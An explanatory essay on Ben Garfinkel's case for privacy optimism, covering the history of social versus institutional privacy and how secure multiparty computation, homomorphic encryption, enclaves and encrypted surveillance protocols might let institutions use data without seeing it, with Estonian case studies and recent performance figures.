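# Ben Garfinkel's case for privacy optimism: could AI strengthen privacy in the long run?

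## What did Garfinkel argue about the history of privacy?

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published "The Case for Privacy Optimism", a blog essay on how technology has changed privacy over the past few centuries and how AI might change it next. He concluded that technology has probably given most people more privacy overall, even though governments and companies now know far more about them than they once did. He thought AI might eventually help people regain some of the privacy they have lost to those institutions.

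The essay is the edited transcript of a talk that grew out of Garfinkel's work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. GovAI listed the essay in its annual report for 2020. An undated Foresight Institute profile describes Garfinkel as a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute and a doctoral student in politics at Oxford, with a degree from Yale in physics and in mathematics and philosophy. He is now GovAI's executive director, according to its *Team* page. He said his main influences were a paper by the computer scientists Joan Feigenbaum, Aaron Segal and Bryan Ford and a blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen. He also credited conversations with Andrew Trask, who leads OpenMined, a group that works on privacy-preserving machine learning.

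### Pessimism and optimism

Garfinkel contrasted two narratives. In the one he called Privacy Pessimism, people used to have much more privacy, technology has gradually eroded it, and AI is about to eliminate what remains. He admitted this was a bit of a caricature but thought most readers would recognise it. As evidence he offered five decades of magazine covers announcing the death of privacy, and "The Right to Privacy", the 1890 law review article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis presented the camera and other new devices as an unprecedented threat. In *Surveillance, privacy and history*, the historian David Vincent dates the first panic over citizens' privacy even earlier, to 1844, when a crisis over postal espionage broke out in Britain.

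The long run of alarms about privacy is a reason to ask how much privacy people had to begin with, though it doesn't show that the latest alarm is false. In Garfinkel's other narrative, Privacy Optimism, people once had very little privacy, technology has tended to increase it, and AI can increase it further. He didn't fully endorse either narrative. He thought technology had given people more of some kinds of privacy and less of others, so whether it has increased privacy overall depends a good deal on which kinds one counts.

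### What he meant by privacy

In Garfinkel's sense, we lose privacy when people learn things about us that we would rather they did not know. The loss is larger the more we mind, or would mind if properly informed. Someone whose middle name is Rufus may be slightly annoyed when colleagues find out, and would not be much more annoyed if he understood all the consequences, so the loss is small. Most people would be far more upset to find all their texts with a partner published online. The definition leaves open whether privacy is valuable in itself or only because it protects other things, such as freedom and security.

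He then divided privacy by who learns about us. We lose social privacy when people in our communities, such as family, neighbours and colleagues, learn things about us, and institutional privacy when governments or companies do. Suppose a man doesn't want his workplace to know his sexual orientation. He loses social privacy if his co-workers find out, and institutional privacy if an advertising company infers it from his browsing and uses it to target ads at him, even if nobody he knows ever finds out.

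Much of the essay depends on this division, and it changes how some older complaints look. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* (2026), an overview of the history of privacy, points out that Warren and Brandeis were well-off men worried about gossip columns. Although a newspaper is a company, they mostly feared exposure to their own circle.

### The rise of social privacy

Garfinkel started his history in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, because material life then changed slowly enough, and was similar enough from place to place, to allow some rough generalisation. People had very little social privacy. A home commonly had a single room for sleeping, several families might share it, and in some places neighbours could walk in freely, so nobody had a private place to keep possessions, hold a conversation or have sex. Most people lived in thinly populated countryside and travelled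 on foot, so they rarely met strangers. Almost all the people you dealt with knew each other, so you could hardly show different sides of yourself to different people. You probably could not read either, so if you had a question about your body or an ethical matter, you had to reveal it to someone else to get an answer.

Poverty made this exposure dangerous. People living just above subsistence relied on their neighbours for help in hard times, so losing their neighbours' approval through gossip could threaten their lives. Leaving to find a more tolerant community was also risky.

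Economic growth did much to change this, because richer people can buy privacy. They can afford homes with more than one bedroom, and they can afford envelopes. As Garfinkel understood it, Americans did not routinely use paper envelopes until the second half of the nineteenth century, because they were expensive and hard to make. Bicycles, trains and cars let people attend a club, a religious meeting or a support group without people at home finding out. He gave most weight to information technology. A girl can look up birth control without telling anyone she knows, and a member of a religious community can explore doubts on an online forum. He also gave the smaller example of e-readers, which let people read *Fifty Shades of Grey* on a train without showing the cover.

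Other writers support Garfinkel's starting point. The Independent quotes Emily Cockayne, a historian of English neighbours, as saying that people in the past knew their neighbours' toilet habits. In *The economics of privacy*, probably the blog post that influenced Garfinkel, Cowen argues that for most people gossip from friends, relatives and colleagues is still a bigger risk than anything a technology company gathers, and that small towns remain bad places to keep a secret.

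### The fall of institutional privacy

Garfinkel gives the example of a king of France in 1400, who had no computers or recording devices, few literate officials, and no way to send information faster than a horse could carry it. The king would have struggled to estimate his kingdom's population, let alone learn what any one person did all day. Today many institutions hold large, usable records about the same person, and each improvement in information technology has made those records larger and easier to use.

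Garfinkel covered this trend only briefly because so many others had described it. The trend began long before computers. According to *Privacy, Power, and the Self*, European surnames became standard partly because governments needed to tell people apart, and in 1879 a Paris police clerk, Alphonse Bertillon, proposed identifying criminals by measurements of the skull and forearm. South Africa introduced a national fingerprint register in 1986, building on the pass laws that restricted where Black people could live and work. India's Aadhaar system, which began in 2009, has enrolled more than 1.3 billion people by fingerprint and iris scan. Registers outlast the purposes that justified them, so a state that records births to provide schools can later use the same list to conscript soldiers.

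Garfinkel conceded that neither trend was steady. Facebook pushed people towards having one identity visible to everyone they knew, which probably reduced social privacy. The spread of end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, probably increased institutional privacy.

There are larger exceptions than these. For much of the twentieth century, American doctors, employers and insurers routinely shared medical records with one another without asking the patient, and the state policed sex between consenting adults. Sarah Igo, whose history of privacy in America the same overview draws on, attributes the later protections to particular legal and political struggles. In both areas Americans gained institutional privacy through law, which doesn't fit well with a story in which technology drives the changes. Garfinkel did say, though, that good governance had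 been essential to whatever people had gained.

### Historians and "ambient privacy"

Most historians of privacy don't identify an overall trend. The field is also young. Keulen and Kroeze note that the first study of privacy in colonial history appeared in 1972, and that the first monograph on the history of privacy, Vincent's *Privacy: A Short History*, came 44 years later. Vincent's history is not linear. He found medieval people complaining about snoopers at their windows, and sixteenth-century building plans with rooms meant to be private. In a review, the medievalist Alfie Bown (2016) welcomed the book as a correction to the common belief that medieval people neither had privacy nor wanted it.

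Evidence that medieval villagers resented snooping supports Garfinkel's argument, even though it seems to count against it. He measures a loss of privacy by how much people mind it, so their resentment is evidence that the old losses were real. If they had been content to live in view of one another, they would have had little to lose, and the later gain in social privacy would be smaller.

Privacy was also unevenly distributed. In pre-modern Europe it belonged to the household, whose head had authority over what happened inside. Women and servants had no private sphere of their own, so a single "pre-industrial level" of privacy averages over people in very different positions. In early twentieth-century America, poor and immigrant families faced home inspections that middle-class families did not. Simone Browne, a scholar of surveillance, traces the deliberate exposure of Black Americans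 to white authority from the antebellum pass system to facial recognition. Garfinkel thought the case for a net gain in privacy was especially strong in countries like the United States, but these histories suggest that even there it is weaker for some groups than for others.

Tiffany Jenkins's *Strangers and Intimates* offers a different chronology. Its publisher, Pan Macmillan, says the book presents private life as a recent and hard-won achievement that began to be dismantled well before the internet. According to the Publishers Weekly review, Jenkins traces the modern idea of private life to the 1500s, when Martin Luther and Thomas More unintentionally gave individuals authority to follow their own convictions. Like Garfinkel, Jenkins thinks privacy was scarce in the past, but she finds an important source of it in religious conflict, long before there were trains or everyone had a bedroom.

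The most direct challenge comes from Maciej Cegłowski, a longtime critic of the technology industry who runs a small web-archiving service. In *The New Wilderness* (2019), he introduced the term "ambient privacy" for the value of everyday dealings going unmonitored and unremembered. He argued that everyday life normally went unrecorded until recently, because recording anything took special arrangements. In his Senate testimony, *Privacy Rights and Data Collection in a Digital Economy* (2019), he went further, claiming that people in past police states were monitored less than citizens of free countries are now, because the authorities lacked the staff and equipment to watch everyone.

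Cegłowski cited estimates that one East German in seven was an informer. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* gives a much lower figure of about 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or roughly one person in ninety, plus some 90,000 full-time officers of the Stasi, the secret police. The lower figure helps Cegłowski's argument, since a smaller network could watch fewer people. But comparing the Stasi with advertisers by how much they record ignores what they do with the records. The Stasi used its files to isolate and destroy potential opponents, and few properly informed people would mind an advertiser logging their clicks as much as that.

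Cegłowski and Garfinkel largely agree about institutional privacy, but they disagree about village life. Villagers had ambient privacy in the sense that nobody kept a permanent file on them, but their neighbours remembered the small things they did. Cegłowski could reply that ambient privacy is a property of the world around us rather than of any one person. If constant monitoring damages a society's capacity to govern itself, as he suspects, then adding up how much each individual minds being monitored won't capture that damage.

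### Did people gain overall?

Garfinkel proposed two ways to compare a rise in one kind of privacy with a fall in the other: a thought experiment and a look at people's behaviour. In the thought experiment, you pick a past year and ask whether you would trade your current levels of both kinds of privacy for those you would have had then. Returning to pre-industrial institutional privacy might mean wiping your data from every government and company server. Returning to pre-industrial social privacy might mean giving your extended family a live, high-definition video feed of your bedroom. If you would refuse the trade, privacy has improved on balance, at least for you. You can repeat the exercise with more recent years.

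The behavioural test is to look at which kind of privacy you choose when the two conflict. You can ask a friend or Google a revealing question. You can buy an embarrassing product with cash at the local shop or order it from Amazon, and you can tell someone in your community that you are attracted to them or swipe on a dating app. People who keep choosing the online option seem to be giving up institutional privacy to protect their social privacy.

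From this, Garfinkel guessed that privacy had mostly improved for most people in most places over the past couple of hundred years. He found the last thirty years, the internet era, more ambiguous, and leaned only tentatively towards thinking privacy had improved. He made an exception for people at the mercy of institutions without adequate restraints. The Chinese state tracks the Uighurs of Xinjiang through phone apps and facial recognition and threatens them with indoctrination camps, and Garfinkel could not imagine calling the past thirty years progress for them. He took the same view of East Germany in the middle of the twentieth century.

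When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter raised an objection that applies to both tests: how much privacy you want depends on how much other people have. If everyone reads *Fifty Shades* in paperback, carrying a copy reveals little, but once everyone else has moved to e-readers, the last person with a paperback stands out. Each person who switches makes not switching more revealing, so a whole population could end up on e-readers, or asking Google, without anyone having cared very much at first. The thought experiment has the same flaw, since you imagine going back with today's expectations, perhaps alone. The objection is a good one for mild embarrassments but weaker for secrets that bring ostracism or violence, because in the village everybody was exposed and the gossip still did harm.

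The behavioural test is also weak because choosing Google over a friend may reveal very little about privacy. Google usually has more information than the friend and is available at any hour. People also can't always refuse to use a service. Cegłowski told the Senate that some American landlords and employers demanded to see applicants' Facebook accounts, and that many schools used the site to reach parents. He wrote in *The New Wilderness* that inferring from such use that people don't care about privacy is like inferring that prisoners are happy because they use the prison library.

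Users' ignorance also makes their choices harder to interpret. Cegłowski, an expert, spent an hour on the privacy policies behind the blogging site Tumblr and still could not tell what it tracked. Garfinkel noted that almost no users understand how companies use their data, and he claimed only that such choices provide some evidence. Other evidence points the other way. After Edward Snowden exposed the scale of American government surveillance in 2013, researchers measured a drop in Google searches for terms related to terrorism, drugs and other sensitive subjects. This suggests that some people avoided these searches once they knew more about who might be watching.

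If a loss of privacy is only as large as our unhappiness about it, a company can shrink the loss by getting us used to it. DeBrabander (2024) argues that social media companies did much to change the norms of sharing, with devices such as Facebook's "like" button. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, cited changed norms when he loosened the site's privacy settings in 2010. Garfinkel's clause about being properly informed covers users who don't know what is happening to them, but users who know and have got used to it have lost nothing by his measure.

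The definition also leaves out people who adapt by keeping quiet. Former targets of the Stasi told the writer Anna Funder that they still chose every word carefully decades after East Germany had ceased to exist. On Garfinkel's definition, a person who never says anything revealing loses no privacy, because the police learn nothing, but most of us would say that person had lost a great deal.

Even a clear gain in privacy might not make people better off. In a note to the essay, Garfinkel wrote that the talk's most questionable assumption was probably that privacy tends to be good. Privacy can harm others, most obviously when it shields a murderer, but also when it lets someone on a date conceal things the other person would want to know. It can also harm the person who seeks it, as when a first-year student takes a single room and misses out on a friendship. Simon, writing in *Boston Review*,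 complains that liberals have forgotten their own earlier doubts about privacy, including the worry that a preoccupation with it becomes a pursuit of loneliness. Legal history supports these doubts more strongly than Garfinkel's examples do. Most American states did not treat marital rape as a crime until the 1970s and 1980s, because the law regarded marriage as a private matter.

Garfinkel argued that AI had almost certainly harmed institutional privacy so far and would probably continue to do so in the near term. But he thought that if researchers could develop practical ways to compute on data that nobody can read, AI and those methods together might greatly reduce what institutions need to learn about the people they serve.

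## How could institutions provide services without seeing people's data?

Garfinkel gave two explanations for why institutions learn so much about us. One is abuse of power, where an institution gathers information for its own ends at our expense, as the Stasi did. The other is practical necessity, where an institution has to learn something about us to provide a service we want. For example, a credit card company can't bill a customer without knowing what they bought. Garfinkel concentrated on necessity because it would remain even under ideal government, and because it makes abuse easier. An institution can misuse data it collected for a good reason, or cite that reason while collecting more than it needs.

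Garfinkel argued that institutions need to learn so much mainly because it is hard to learn one fact about a person without learning others. But AI could do tasks that now require employees to read our data, and cryptography could let computers run that AI on data nobody can read.

### Lumpy information and three hopes

Garfinkel called information "lumpy" when learning the one thing you need often means learning, or being able to learn, many others. A guard who wants to know whether a backpack contains a bomb can open it and see everything inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. A phone company has to know whom its customers call and when, and those records can reveal that someone is having chemotherapy. On this view, institutional privacy has declined largely because institutions provide more services than they used to, and they get a lump of information with each one.

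A sniffer dog can detect explosives in a backpack without showing the guard what else is inside. Garfinkel hoped AI could do something similar. It could remove sensitive details from data before anyone looks at it, as when the police equipment company Axon used AI to blur bystanders' faces in body-camera footage. It could also reduce the number of people who read data. For example, if software answers customers' requests, employees don't have to open the customers' accounts. But the company still holds readable files, which a thief or a government might obtain.

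Garfinkel's most ambitious hope was that institutions could avoid collecting readable data. For example, a dating app could tell two users that they had matched without the company learning how either had swiped.

### Adding numbers nobody can see

The hope that institutions could provide services without seeing people's data depends mostly on secure multiparty computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let several parties jointly compute a result without seeing each other's inputs. Garfinkel explained it by distinguishing input parties, who supply the data; computing parties, who process it; and results parties, who receive the answer. On an ordinary dating app, the users are both input and results parties, and the company is the only computing party, so it sees every swipe. MPC splits the computing between at least two parties, each of which sees only data that looks like nonsense.

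The simplest kind of MPC uses secret sharing, which splits a piece of data into parts that reveal nothing on their own but restore the data when enough are combined. Suppose three people want to know their total income without revealing their individual incomes, which are 30, 45 and 60, in thousands. They do all their sums modulo 1000, which means keeping only the last three digits. The first person picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 712, and sends it to Server A. She sends 318 to Server B, because 712 + 318 = 1030, which is 30 modulo 1000. The other two do the same with their incomes.

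| Income | Share sent to Server A | Share sent to Server B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 712 | 318 |
| 45 | 205 | 840 |
| 60 | 950 | 110 |
| **Total, modulo 1000** | **867** | **268** |

Each server adds up its own column and announces the total. The three people add the totals, 867 + 268 = 1135, and drop the thousands digit to learn that they earn 135 between them. Server A can't learn anything from the number 712, however fast its computer, because every income from 0 to 999 fits it equally well, each with exactly one share that Server B might be holding.

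Even when the protocol works perfectly, its answer can reveal someone's data. If the first two people tell each other what they earn, they can subtract 30 and 45 from 135 and find that the third earns 60.

Differential privacy adds a measured amount of random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. A procedure is ε-differentially private if including or leaving out any one person's data changes the probability of any given set of results by a factor of at most e^ε. For a sum, the average size of the noise is usually the most that one person could contribute, divided by ε. If incomes can't exceed 100 and ε is 1, the noise will move the total up or down by about 100 on average. That would make a total of 135 useless, but it would hardly affect the total for a million people. Differential privacy therefore suits statistics about large groups much better than small ones.

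### From addition to any computation

Addition was easy because each server could add its own column without consulting the other. Multiplication is harder. Suppose the servers hold shares of two secret numbers, x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, where Server A has x₁ and y₁ and Server B has x₂ and y₂. The product is

xy = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂.

Server A can calculate the first term and Server B the last. Each of the middle terms needs one share from each server, and neither server can send its share to the other without exposing the secret.

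In the usual solution, the servers start with shares of two random numbers, u and v, and of their product, uv. Neither server knows any of the three. They then tell each other enough to work out d = x − u and e = y − v, which look random because u and v are random. Since

xy = uv + dv + eu + de,

each server can now calculate its own share of the product. Every multiplication therefore uses up some prepared random numbers and requires the servers to exchange messages.

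Addition and multiplication are enough to build any program that runs for a limited time. Computers store data as bits, each either 0 or 1. Multiplying two bits gives 1 only if both are 1, which is the logical operation AND, and subtracting a bit from 1 gives NOT. Any such program can be built from AND and NOT, which is why Garfinkel could say that there is no limit in principle on what MPC can do. But a step that is trivial on readable data, such as checking which of two numbers is larger, can require a long series of multiplications and messages.

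Garfinkel stressed that MPC can keep data secret as long as at least one computing party honestly follows the protocol. In the example, Servers A and B could collude and add 712 to 318, but if either refuses, the other learns nothing. But one honest party doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Server B could add 10 to its total, and nobody would notice unless the protocol included extra checks. Server B could also quit halfway through. People could also lie about their incomes, and no protocol can prevent that.

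Many practical systems also need more than one honest party. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems for running language models and similar AI on hidden data. Most of them assume that every party follows the protocol, even if some try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Some are faster because they add a third party that is assumed not to collude with the others. Two systems with the same running time may therefore provide quite different privacy guarantees.

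### The Estonian student study

Garfinkel's main example of MPC in use is an Estonian study described in *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016). Of the students who enrolled in information and communication technology (ICT) courses between 2006 and 2012, 43% had quit by the end of 2012. Universities suspected that employers were hiring students before they could finish. To check this, researchers had to link education records to tax records, which Estonian law on data protection and tax secrecy made very difficult.

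The education ministry and the tax board split every value into shares before it left their systems, and sent the shares to servers run by the state's information systems authority, the finance ministry's IT centre and the company Cybernetica. Statisticians at a research centre, CentAR, received only the results. The computation covered 623,361 education records and 10,495,760 tax records. The organisers left one step outside MPC. The education ministry sent the tax board a list of students' ID numbers so that the study wouldn't have to include every taxpayer in the country.

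Preparing the data took about 385 hours of computing, or 16 days. A larger set of test data had taken only 60 hours on a local network, but the real servers had to exchange messages over the internet. The statisticians also found it hard to spot mistakes in data they couldn't see. One error in the handling of missing values made most students appear to have no income, and fixing it meant repeating about six days of computation. An analyst then used the old script by accident, which added another eight days. A different error produced graphs that looked plausible, so the team caught it very late, and some of the graphs never made it into the final report.

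Only about 20% of ICT students graduated. Those studying for bachelor's degrees worked no more than students in other subjects, which counts against the idea that jobs explain why ICT students in particular did so badly, though ICT students at master's level did work more. Garfinkel said the researchers had calculated the correlation between working and not graduating, but the paper's main findings don't include it. The team had written software for logistic regression, which could have measured the relationship while allowing for other factors, but ran out of time to use it.

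The strongest evidence for MPC comes from a parallel study that used k-anonymity, a more conventional method. The statisticians left out anyone whose educational details didn't match those of at least two other people. This removed 10% to 30% of the sample and shifted estimates of how many students worked by 4% to 13%. *Using k-anonymization for registry data* (Anspal, Kaska and Seppo, 2017) also reports substantial differences between the two sets of employment estimates. So MPC gave more accurate results as well as better protection. The team didn't use differential privacy because they wanted the results to be as accurate as possible. They relied instead on other limits on what the statisticians could ask for.

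Estonia's data protection authority decided that the study didn't involve processing personal data and so needed no permission. That is an encouraging precedent for Garfinkel, but the study doesn't test his most ambitious hope, which is that institutions could provide services without collecting data. The tax board and the ministry already had readable records and kept them. MPC only prevented anyone from creating a new combined database.

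### What computing on hidden data costs

The other main technique is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. It needs only one server. A user encrypts a question and sends it to a company, whose computer produces an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt. Fully homomorphic encryption can handle any computation.

In 2020 Garfinkel described all these techniques as wildly impractical for most purposes and didn't expect to see them everywhere within a decade. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) reported that training an AI model with MPC was about 1,000 times slower than training it normally, and that fully homomorphic encryption made computation about a billion times slower. Most of the report's text dated from 2017, so these are best read as figures from the late 2010s.

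Homomorphic encryption has become much faster since then. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Producing the first token of the reply took 241 seconds on one Nvidia B200 chip, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds it takes without encryption. Eight chips cut the time to 43 seconds. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) did the same step in 21.6 seconds on eight workstation chips. The 12,000-fold slowdown isn't strictly comparable with Garfinkel's figure of a billion, which wasn't about this task, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

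Much of the gain came from software. The model's parameters would have taken 112 terabytes of memory when encoded for encrypted computation, but Jayashankar and colleagues compressed them to less than one terabyte.

It is harder to say how much MPC has improved. The table gives the times that Das and colleagues collected for generating one token with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Method | Time per token | What else to know |
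| --- | --- | --- |
| Two servers plus a dealer who prepares random keys | 23–38 seconds | Excludes preparing 255–419 gigabytes of keys per query |
| Three servers using secret sharing | 164 seconds | Servers exchange 2.1 gigabytes per token |
| Two parties combining MPC and homomorphic encryption | 832 seconds | Servers exchange 5.6 gigabytes per token |
| Homomorphic encryption alone | About 28 minutes | 52 seconds on average if 32 queries run together |

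A chatbot that took even 23 seconds per word would be too slow for conversation. Smaller models are more practical. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports running BERT-large, an older model suited to jobs such as sorting documents, in about three seconds, although each run needs a new 37-gigabyte key. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest starting with work that can wait, such as a hospital checking genetic data for disease risk.

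The harder problem for Garfinkel's argument is that AI models have grown faster than the cryptography has improved. Das and colleagues found that the largest conventional language model anyone had run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record unchanged since 2024, while ordinary models had passed a trillion. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they project costs 1,000 to 100,000 times higher than normal. Garfinkel's argument depends on AI good enough to replace the employees who read our data, and the models most able to do that are the hardest to run on hidden data.

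Users can't adopt these cryptographic methods on their own either. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in AI services, notes that all the methods require the provider to run the protocol. A company that makes money from reading its customers' data has little reason to pay thousands of times more to provide its service without seeing that data.

### Secure enclaves

Companies that want to offer private AI today mostly use special hardware instead. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a chip meant to process data that the machine's operator cannot read. The data arrives encrypted, the chip decrypts it inside the sealed area, and the model then runs on it as usual. This avoids most of the overhead of MPC. *SecureInfer* (2025) describes a design that keeps only the most sensitive parts of a language model's work in an enclave and gives the rest to an ordinary graphics chip.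 The design ran nearly as fast as a system with no enclave, and faster than one that ran entirely inside an enclave.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, WhatsApp's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute all rely on protected hardware of this general kind. When a task is too demanding for a phone, the phone checks cryptographic evidence that a protected server is running approved software, then sends the task there. These services come closer than anything else to delivering Garfinkel's third hope to ordinary people, but users have to trust the chip's designer and whoever guards the building. Enclaves are supposed to keep out the server's operator, who has physical access by default. In 2025 several teams showed that someone with physical access could defeat widely used Intel and AMD enclaves by attaching inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory.

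### Weaknesses in the cryptography

MPC and homomorphic encryption require trust in mathematics rather than in hardware, and AI has recently begun to test the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described AI-assisted attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

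More serious news came in December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the findings don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They didn't name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027.

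Some forms of MPC are much less exposed to such discoveries than others. As the income example shows, secret sharing doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard. Three servers can multiply as well as add without relying on a hard problem, if no two of them collude. Two servers working alone generally need one, because they have to create the random numbers for multiplication without either server learning those numbers. Systems that rely on a dealer's keys typically need a secure cipher such as AES to keep the keys to a manageable size.

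Even pure secret sharing needs a safe way to deliver the shares. The Estonian servers communicated over links set up with RSA, an older encryption method, using 2,432-bit keys. Anyone who recorded all the shares in transit and later broke the encryption on the links could reconstruct the original records. The Financial Times reported that the new findings don't break RSA with 2,048-bit keys, which are shorter than the ones the Estonians used. But tax and medical records can stay sensitive for decades, and switching to a better method now doesn't protect data that somebody has already recorded.

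Homomorphic encryption depends on different mathematical problems, which involve grids of points called lattices. The companies said the weaknesses they disclosed in December are unrelated to the results on lattices that Anthropic had shared with cryptographers in November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, examines those results. The most prominent is an attack on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. It would need a large quantum computer and is nowhere near practical against the current standards.

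CIRG didn't assess homomorphic encryption, but the attack may matter more there. The attack's advantage over older ones grows with the degree, which is the size of each structured component. The American standards keep the degree at 256 and add components to increase security. The encrypted language models described above use a degree of 65,536. This doesn't mean anyone can break them, but designers of such systems may have to allow a larger margin of safety, which would make the systems even slower.

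## Can surveillance and treaty inspection reveal only what they need to?

In 2018, two years before the privacy essay, Garfinkel gave a talk on surveillance at the Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco. He said governments might watch people so closely that political freedom suffers, or too little to prevent a catastrophe. It is currently hard for a small group to hurt more than a few hundred people, but synthetic biology, for example, might one day let a small group design a pathogen that harms many more. He asked the audience to imagine that anyone could build a nuclear weapon from household materials. Somebody would almost certainly use one, and preventing that would probably take very pervasive surveillance. He claimed only that a real technology might turn out this way, not that one would.

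People usually assume that reducing one of these dangers increases the other. Garfinkel thought it implausible to deny this trade-off entirely, but he also thought people spent too much time arguing over how to balance the two dangers and too little looking for technology that could reduce the trade-off. He pointed to a similar trade-off between security and accountability. Governments often refuse to say how they choose whom to search, because people who know the rules can evade them.

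### Dogs, officers and software

Garfinkel's model for better surveillance was the sniffer dog, which can find a bomb without revealing what else is in a bag. A dog also makes the search easy to check, because the bag's owner can see that the officer used one and hear whether it barked. The privacy protection depends on the dog's accuracy, since every false alarm leads an officer to open an innocent person's bag.

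Garfinkel thought automated searches could have similar advantages over human officers. Auditors can read a program's source code, but they can't read an officer's brain. Software can log everything it does, whereas analysts have to be trusted to record their own actions. If police use one program in thousands of cases, an auditor can examine that program instead of thousands of officers. Software also has no personal reasons to search for someone. Analysts at the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, looked up former girlfriends often enough to have a name for it, LOVEINT.

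Garfinkel's best argument was about error rates. Police in the United States need reasonable suspicion or probable cause for many searches, but hardly anyone knows how often a given officer's suspicions are right. Researchers can measure how often a facial recognition system is wrong, so the public can debate how many mistakes to accept. His argument from source code is weaker, because the code of a modern AI system explains little about its decisions, and he acknowledged that AI is often a black box. Logs help only if someone independent reads them.

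### Finding one phone among 150,000

In the High Country Bandits case, the FBI identified one of the robbers by collecting the numbers of about 150,000 people whose phones had been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed. Only his phone had been at all the relevant places at the relevant times.

Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, proposed a way to find the one phone without seeing the others. Several government agencies take part, and the phone numbers reach them already encrypted under all the agencies' keys. The encryption includes some randomness, so the same number looks different each time it appears, and nobody can match the entries. The search then has three steps:

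1. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of random encryption and adds a layer of a different kind, which always turns the same number into the same code.
2. Once every agency has had its turn, they look for codes that appear in all three sets of records. They still can't tell whose numbers these are.
3. The agencies together decrypt only the codes that match.

This works because the layers can come off in any order. The second kind of encryption raises a number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime. If the prime is 23 and two agencies use the powers 3 and 7, the number 5 becomes 10 and then 14. In the opposite order, 5 becomes 17 and then also 14. Real systems use enormous primes so that nobody can work backwards from the result.

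In *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016) reported that the original program took 116.2 minutes to search 150,000 entries and a new version took 10.5 minutes. Either would be fast enough for an investigation that lasts days. If a search matches far more people than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key to prevent the search from revealing any numbers. But all the participants work for the government, and if they all colluded, they could decrypt everything. The protection would be stronger if a court or another independent body held one of the keys.

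The 2016 paper also covers contact chaining, in which investigators look for a suspect's associates, the associates of those associates, and so on. If each person contacts 30 others, three steps reach 27,000 people. Anyone who has called the same popular pizza place as the suspect is only two steps away. The new protocol produces the list in encrypted form. Agencies can compare it with other encrypted lists and decrypt only the few entries that appear on all of them.

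American police have relied heavily on a cruder method, the geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were near a crime. Google received 982 of these in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. After a credit union robbery in Virginia, Google gave police location data without names for every phone within 150 metres, then more data on a shorter list of phones, and finally three names. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining such data, even for a short period, is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The court didn't decide whether the warrant was valid. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), it remains unclear whether police can draft a valid geofence warrant at all. An encrypted search might satisfy judges more easily because it exposes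 fewer bystanders, but *Chatrie* didn't involve one.

Google had already made a simpler change in July 2025, when it moved this location data from its servers to users' devices. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for the data. This protects robbers as well as bystanders, which is the trade-off Segal and his co-authors were trying to avoid.

### Why Estonia didn't adopt its fraud detector

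In the 2018 talk, Garfinkel also described a system for detecting value-added tax (VAT) fraud without collecting companies' financial records. He said he believed the Estonian government was using it, but Estonia never adopted it, as he wrote in his 2021 report.

Estonia was losing more than €220 million a year to VAT avoidance. In 2013 its president blocked a law requiring companies to report their invoices, partly because the reports would have created a database of almost all the country's business secrets. In *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*, Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues describe an alternative they prototyped using MPC. Companies would split their invoices into secret shares and send them to three servers, run by the tax board, a traders' association and a state registry centre. The servers would compare sellers' and customers' declarations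 and flag any customer that claimed to have bought more than the seller had declared. The tax board would see only risk scores until it asked for a suspicious company's records.

The team tested the prototype on artificial data and estimated that it would need ten days and about €20,000 of hardware to process a month of real data (50 million transactions from 80,000 companies). The tax board didn't mind the price, but it was used to processing VAT returns in three days. Its analysts also objected that the other organisations running servers would have to know the rules for spotting fraud, which the board had always kept to itself. The president later accepted a revised law, and the board went ahead with an unencrypted system, even though it had agreed that MPC offered better protection.

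The analysts' objection is an example of Garfinkel's trade-off between security and accountability. In the talk he suggested that zero-knowledge proofs could reduce this trade-off. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours without telling him which is which. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again, and you say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and you would have less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. So after 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which is which.

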